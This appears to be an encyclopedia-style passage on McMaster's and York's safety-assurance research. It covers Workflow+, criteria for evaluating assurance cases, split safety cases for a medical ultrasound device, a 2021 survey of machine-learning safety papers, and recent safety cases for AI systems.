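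Paige and colleagues also propose interface contracts, which specify what must be true before a process starts and when it counts as finished. The review of the whole hazard list, for example, can't begin until reviewers have approved every individual hazard. This stops a team from approving a list while some of its entries are in doubt, but reviewers can still miss problems.

In Workflow+, experts agree on the plan, including what counts as acceptable evidence, before anyone knows the results. Annable and colleagues argue that this reduces confirmation bias, because a team can't shape the argument to fit whatever evidence it happens to have. But they say Workflow+ doesn't itself ensure that a plan covers what matters for safety, which they leave to the experts.

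This answer concedes most of the objection. It also leaves Workflow+ close to certifying a product because its developers followed a process, which McSCert dislikes. The framework avoids this most clearly where a constraint applies to the product itself. For example, ISO 26262 recommends small interfaces and loosely connected software components, and a tool could check a sufficiently detailed design model for both. The objection applies fully where the only evidence is a reviewer's approval.

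### Tracing the effects of a design change

Carmakers usually modify last year's vehicle rather than design one from scratch, and they would like to reuse its safety case too. Change impact analysis identifies which parts of the safety case a modification affects. *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, 2024) uses the links in Workflow+ models to do this.

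In an invented example, a carmaker changes the braking software so that a driver can no longer cancel unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator. The analysis starts at the changed behaviour and follows the links to the controllability rating, which was based on the driver being able to intervene, then to the ASIL, the claim that the ASIL is correct and any later work that relied on it. It also shows the engineers which process produced the rating, so they know what to redo. The severity rating can stay the same because it doesn't depend on the driver's ability to cancel the braking.

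The analysis can miss something, leaving the carmaker with a claim that is no longer true, or flag too much, so that engineers waste time rechecking things that haven't changed. Detailed links help with both problems, but only if someone has recorded them. If nobody recorded that the controllability rating depended on the accelerator, the analysis will miss that dependency.

The analysis that Paige and colleagues described in 2022 was still coarse. It uses queries, some written in EOL, to find every part of an assurance case that a change might affect. To be safe, these queries overestimate, and at worst they flag a very large part of the assurance case. Paige and colleagues hoped that interface contracts would narrow the results by recording which parts of its input a process uses.

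Over-the-air software updates make the problem more urgent. In a workshop, a technician can inspect the car before an update and reverse the update if it fails. Annable and colleagues point out that a remote update has to do both automatically, on cars with different parts and maintenance histories, and that a failed update could leave the driver stranded somewhere dangerous. Each update also creates a new variant of the car with its own safety case to maintain, and updates are becoming too frequent for existing methods to keep up.

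### Keeping system details out of the argument

Early Workflow+ arguments followed the structure of the system. An argument for a car with 200 hazards would contain 200 nearly identical claims and would change whenever a hazard changed. Annable and colleagues found that the diagrams became cluttered even for a toy example.

They now write one claim that covers every hazard and keep the details in the evidence. For example, they put the plan and results of each test in the test documents, and state in the argument that every test was adequately planned and passed. Most of the argument then stays the same from one car to the next. In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, a paper for the SAFECOMP 2025 conference, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) turned this experience into principles for structuring information about a system. They see two major obstacles to better assurance cases: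 unnecessary system detail, and the lack of a workable, systematic way to generate arguments that are sound and easy to understand.

Although the weaving method tried to get more of the system into the argument, the two approaches are compatible as long as a reader can get from the general claim to the details. Annable and colleagues say that nothing is lost, because the links are still there. The information does remain, but a doubtful rating is easier to overlook as one of 200 entries behind a single claim than as a claim of its own, so reviewers would have to open the evidence and sample it.

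### Use in industry

McSCert developed Workflow+ with General Motors, and its main industrial trial was a project on safety-critical components for autonomous vehicles. *Assurance of Complex Software-Intensive Systems using WF+*, a 2020 tutorial by Annable, Askarpour and colleagues, reports that their partners found it a systematic way to model previously ad hoc safety processes, and better at tracing changes. This evidence is encouraging but limited to the developers' summary of their partners' opinions, with no measurements of time saved or errors caught.

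Chiang (2021) worked on an editor for the framework in a master's thesis, and Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described lessons from building Eclipse-based tools for it with a large carmaker. Paige and colleagues recall several cases before then in which discussions revealed that domain experts and Workflow+ users had different ideas of what a model meant, so a tool could check the model correctly but still check the wrong thing.

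According to the 2024 slides, Annable and colleagues were still working on support for families of similar cars and on a method for semi-automatic argument generation, so generating an assurance case still involved much manual work. They could produce separate pieces of argument for separate processes, but the framework gave no specific guidance on how to combine them into an argument that the whole system was safe. They planned to use NASA's work on the Overarching Properties to do this. These properties require that the specification captures what people want (intent), that the system meets the specification (correctness) and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

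Paige's former colleagues at York have continued similar work without him. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a method that also evaluates the assurance case while the system is running, using live data, with an autonomous underwater vehicle as the example. This could reveal that an assumption no longer holds even when nobody has changed the design. At McMaster, de Moraes Machado, Lawford and colleagues (2025), including Paige, proposed a metamodel for tracing links between several assurance cases, with a medical system as a conceptual example.

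## Evaluating assurance cases and the safety of machine learning

An assurance case can follow every rule of its notation and still give readers little reason to believe it. The review of the Royal Air Force's loss of a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted how safety cases can turn into paperwork, according to Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. At McMaster, Paige and his colleagues studied how reviewers could tell good cases from bad ones. They also looked at two kinds of system for which assurance arguments are hard to make: medical devices whose effects vary between patients, and products that contain machine learning.

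### Criteria for structure and content

Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues (2019), in *Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases*, separate the structure of a case from its content. Paige and Lawford were the other two authors. Only a few of the criteria are specific to safety, so most would also suit a case about security, for example. The same four authors added a procedure for applying them in 2020. The fullest account is a doctoral thesis that Wassyng supervised, Chowdhury's *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), which lists twelve criteria:

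| Part | Criterion | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Syntax | Shapes and links follow the notation |
| Structure | Traceability | Evidence points to specific items in the project's documents |
| Structure | Robustness | A likely change affects only a small part of the case |
| Structure | Understandability | The layout helps readers find their way around |
| Structure | Efficiency | The structure saves work for writers and reviewers |
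| Content | Convincing basis | The top claim is achievable, the reasoning is explicit and the team has guarded against confirmation bias |
| Content | Rigour | The reasoning is precise enough for others to check |
| Content | Hazard analysis | Competent people used suitable methods to look for hazards |
| Content | Completeness | Any claim about "all" of something justifies the word |
| Content | Repeated arguments | A reused pattern fits each place where it appears |
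| Content | Remaining risk | The risk is as low as reasonably practicable |
| Content | Confidence | The argument as a whole deserves trust |

The last criterion doesn't require a score. Chowdhury warns that numerical measures of confidence depend on subjective inputs and sometimes give implausible results.

### A weak argument about brakes

In an invented example, a carmaker's assurance case has the top claim "The braking system is safe" and two subclaims. The first, "Engineers have dealt with every hazard", cites a hazard log in which all the entries are closed. The second, "The software works", cites a report of 500 passed tests.

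The structure is mostly fine. The diagram is small and easy to read, and a GSN tool would find no errors in it. But the case cites the test report as a whole and doesn't link individual tests to requirements, so after a design change, nobody could tell from the case which tests to repeat.

Chowdhury gives "System X is safe" as an example of a top claim that isn't feasible, because a claim needs a stated context and assumptions. A better claim about a car's brakes would be that they behave as required and don't make the car less safe, over their expected lifetime and in their intended environment.

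The subclaims are also not enough to establish the top claim. Chowdhury normally uses four subclaims: the requirements are right, the product meets them, it stays safe through maintenance, and people operate it within its assumptions. The weak argument doesn't mention maintenance, so it would look just as complete if garages often refitted the brakes wrongly.

The word "every" is the biggest problem because, as with the hazard reviews in Workflow+, nobody can be sure that the log is complete. Other claims of completeness are easier to support. Engineers know what the possible test inputs are, even if there are too many to try, and they have established methods for choosing a sample. They can also check mathematically that a function table, like the ones at Darlington, covers every input. For hazards, Chowdhury asks for an additional claim that competent people made a serious attempt to find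 more, perhaps with a second method of analysis, and found none, which at least gives a reviewer something to examine.

The 500 tests may suffer from confirmation bias. If the team ran only tests it expected to pass, the number means little. Chowdhury recommends agreeing in advance on what counts as evidence, as in Workflow+, and recording objections to each claim and the answers to them. An obvious objection here is that the tests may not have checked whether the brakes can engage by themselves.

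### How well the criteria work

Setting acceptance criteria in advance has exposed at least one weakness. Chowdhury wrote an assurance case template for over-the-air car updates and compared it with Uptane, an existing design for securing such updates. The template required secure communication, but in Uptane's sample code the car's main control unit requested the time from a server in unsigned plain text. An attacker who intercepted the messages could make some of the car's control units accept the new time while others did not. Depending on how a manufacturer had built its system, this might let the attacker install incompatible software versions. A Microsoft tool had already identified the underlying threat, so the template helped mainly by turning it into a requirement that somebody then checked.

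Developers know the system better than outside reviewers do and can compare several versions of an argument. Reviewers are less likely to share the team's assumptions, but they can't check everything and rely on what the developers wrote down. Chowdhury advises reviewers to question any unexplained claim of completeness, and thinks they should be free to reject a case that is too hard to read.

The criteria can conflict. For example, the developers of Workflow+ later chose a single claim for all hazards, which is efficient but makes the reasoning about any one hazard harder to see.

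The procedure breaks each criterion into rules and produces a list of violations, with recommendations at different levels of urgency. Experts set these levels by judgement, so two groups could rank the same fault differently. In the main trial, Chowdhury evaluated an assurance case for a coffee cup from the viewpoints of a developer and an external reviewer. The trial demonstrates the procedure clearly, but it can't show whether independent reviewers would agree with each other or find more faults than they would by careful reading alone.

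### Separate cases for a machine and a treatment

Some assurance cases are hard to review because they cover too much. McSCert had this problem with Arrayus's focused ultrasound machine, which heats and destroys diseased tissue while an MRI scanner guides the treatment and monitors the patient. Doctors could use the machine for several conditions, including pancreatic cancer and uterine fibroids (growths in the womb), and two patients may react differently to the same dose.

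*Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, 2023) proposes writing two linked assurance cases. Paige, Wassyng and two people from Arrayus were among the co-authors. The technological case considers the device purely as a machine. It covers whether the device delivers the right energy to the right place, as well as hazards unrelated to a particular treatment. The clinical case covers what the energy does to patients in a specific treatment. The idea came from the nuclear industry, where many countries require safety systems to be separate from control systems, which keeps the safety systems simple enough to certify.

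With invented figures, suppose the technological case establishes that the machine can focus its energy to within 1 mm of a chosen point. The clinical case for fibroids is that 2 mm is accurate enough and that the machine achieves this, as the technological case shows. If a treatment close to a major blood vessel needed accuracy of 0.5 mm, its clinical case would fail, and the manufacturer would have to improve the machine or drop the treatment.

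The clinical case may refer to the technological case, but not the other way round. If the technological case said an error of 1 mm was acceptable because the tissue around a fibroid can tolerate it, that case would depend on one treatment, and the manufacturer would have to reopen it for every new one. The argument could also become circular, with each case relying on the other to show that the machine was accurate enough. When references run only one way, the technological case can stay the same for a new treatment as long as the machine is capable of it.

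Deevy and colleagues show only the top levels of the two cases, without the evidence underneath. They believe the split makes the argument much simpler but don't measure this. They mention using one technological case for several treatments only as a possibility. Their longer version, *Redesigning Medical Device Assurance* (2023), draws on experience with the ultrasound machine during its development. The follow-up *Linking Medical Device Assurance Cases* describes the lack of traceability between the two cases as a key gap. Without traceability, the manufacturer could change the machine's accuracy and leave the clinical case citing the old figure.

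The boundary between the cases may also be hard to maintain. The technological case can cover how far a pulse might stray, but the harm depends on which tissue it hits. If the operator adjusts the dose after looking at the MRI images, the patient's reaction also becomes one of the machine's inputs. The approach also relies on engineers being able to specify what the machine should do with each input, which is much harder if the machine has learned its behaviour from data.

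### The 2021 survey of machine learning

Engineers can write a requirement for a pedal sensor and test the sensor against it. A program that learns to recognise pedestrians from thousands of images has no line of code that defines a pedestrian, and it may fail on people who look different from those in its training data. Standards such as ISO 26262 weren't written for this kind of software.

Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting machine learning into safety-critical systems faster than they were studying the dangers. Paige, Lawford and Diskin were the other authors. To find out, they counted papers published between 2015 and 2020. They chose 16 journals and conferences in safety, software engineering and machine learning, and looked for titles that combined a word such as "safety" or "risk"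 with a machine learning term. They added some relevant papers they already knew about and ended up with 140:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using machine learning in safety-critical systems | 38 |
| Safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 |
| Using machine learning to analyse safety | 74 |

The numbers add up to 148 because some papers cover more than one subject.

The authors had expected far more papers on using machine learning than on making it safe. Instead they found nearly equal numbers, which they thought "too good to be true", and they suspected their search. Someone who writes about steering a car with a neural network may not put "safety" in the title, because steering obviously affects safety. They therefore added two transport conferences and searched them for machine learning terms alone. This time the gap was large. They found no papers on the safety of systems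 containing machine learning in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple at the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation Systems.

Askarpour and colleagues concluded that their hypothesis would have been true before 2020, when the number of safety papers increased. They thought the problem remained in the car industry, if the two conferences were representative.

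### Problems with the count

The survey is an interesting record of what worried safety researchers in 2021, but its measurements are rough. The transport search isn't comparable with the main one because it dropped the safety keywords. This brought in many more papers on uses of machine learning, and would probably have done the same at the other 16 venues. The near absence of safety papers is harder to explain away, although car safety researchers may have published elsewhere.

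The main search also returned papers unrelated to systems that can injure people. At least two of the 140 are about "safe screening rules" in statistics, where "safe" means that a shortcut for discarding variables can't change the answer.

The totals also contain a mistake. Askarpour and colleagues break the papers down by research community, and those figures add up to 41 on using machine learning, 41 on its safety and 76 on safety analysis, instead of 38, 36 and 74. Overlap between subjects can't explain this, because each journal or conference belongs to only one community. The differences are small, and safety analysis has far more papers either way. But the finding about 2020 depends on a change in a single year, so even small errors could affect it.

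The paper concludes that researchers in software engineering and machine learning tend to ignore the effect of machine learning on safety, but this fits its data badly. By its count, the software engineering venues had seven papers on the safety of these systems and four on using machine learning in them, while the machine learning venues had 19 and 23. The count also doesn't measure quality, and one thorough study of how pedestrian detectors fail could be more useful than ten superficial ones.

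### Safety cases for AI since the survey

Interest in safety cases has since spread from components such as pedestrian detectors to general-purpose AI models. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain why traditional safety cases are not enough for AI systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and often have no correct answers to test it against. The supplier may also update the model without telling the companies that built products on it. Sommerville, Paige and their co-authors raised a similar problem in 2011 about coalitions of systems, whose members can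 change after a regulator has approved the whole.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable templates for assurance cases and apply them to a government system in which an AI reviewer and a human evaluate tenders together. Because nobody knew for certain which evaluations were correct, Lee and colleagues compared this arrangement with pairs of human reviewers on 200 synthetic tenders. The rate of inconsistent decisions was 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% with the AI, below a limit of 5% set in advance. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

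This argument has strengths by the McMaster criteria. It claims only that the new process is no worse than the old one, and the limit was set before the results were known. But consistency is weak evidence of a good decision, since two reviewers with the same bias can agree and both be wrong. Synthetic tenders may also lack the oddities of real ones.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI take their name from safety engineering but omit much of its method. They argue that developers too often wait until a model is finished and then point to tests that found nothing dangerous. An aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise a published template for giving evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without an argument connecting the two. Chowdhury had made a similar complaint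 about GSN diagrams that leave the reasoning implicit.

This criticism seems fair, although developers can't plan in detail for abilities they discover only after training. They could still record from the start why they chose particular data and training methods, and add test results later.

The BIG Argument also comes from York, but Paige is not one of its seven authors. Habli and Hawkins had earlier worked with him on the weaving method, and McDermid had worked with him on developing safety arguments in steps. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to cover the whole system in which a model operates, including the people and organisations around it, and to weigh safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy.

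One of their examples is a system that recommends treatments for sepsis. Giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose pressure is already high would be dangerous, so the developers penalise the model during training for recommending it. A clinical risk therefore shapes the model itself, which is awkward for the one-way rule of Deevy and colleagues. A technological case could list the penalty as a requirement, but justifying it would mean referring to the clinical case. According to McSCert, Deevy is doing a doctorate at McMaster on the safety of systems that rely heavily on AI. It is unclear whether this research will revisit the split between the two cases.

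The newer papers deal with several problems that the McMaster group had worked on, but this doesn't show that the group influenced them. It is also uncertain how much safety cases help. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work.

### Paige's statements on AI

Paige doesn't seem to have made a public statement of his own about AI in safety-critical software or modelling. The 13 areas of expertise listed on his McMaster University profile don't include AI or machine learning. dblp lists a 2019 paper he wrote with Zolotas, Kolovos and others on using classification algorithms to infer the types of elements in models. That paper concerns machine learning as a modelling aid rather than its safety in cars.

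The 2021 survey, which he wrote with four co-authors, is therefore the best guide to his position. They said the rapid spread of machine learning in safety-critical systems made them uneasy, but they were encouraged that research on its safety was catching up in many fields. They took no position on AI alignment or more advanced AI.
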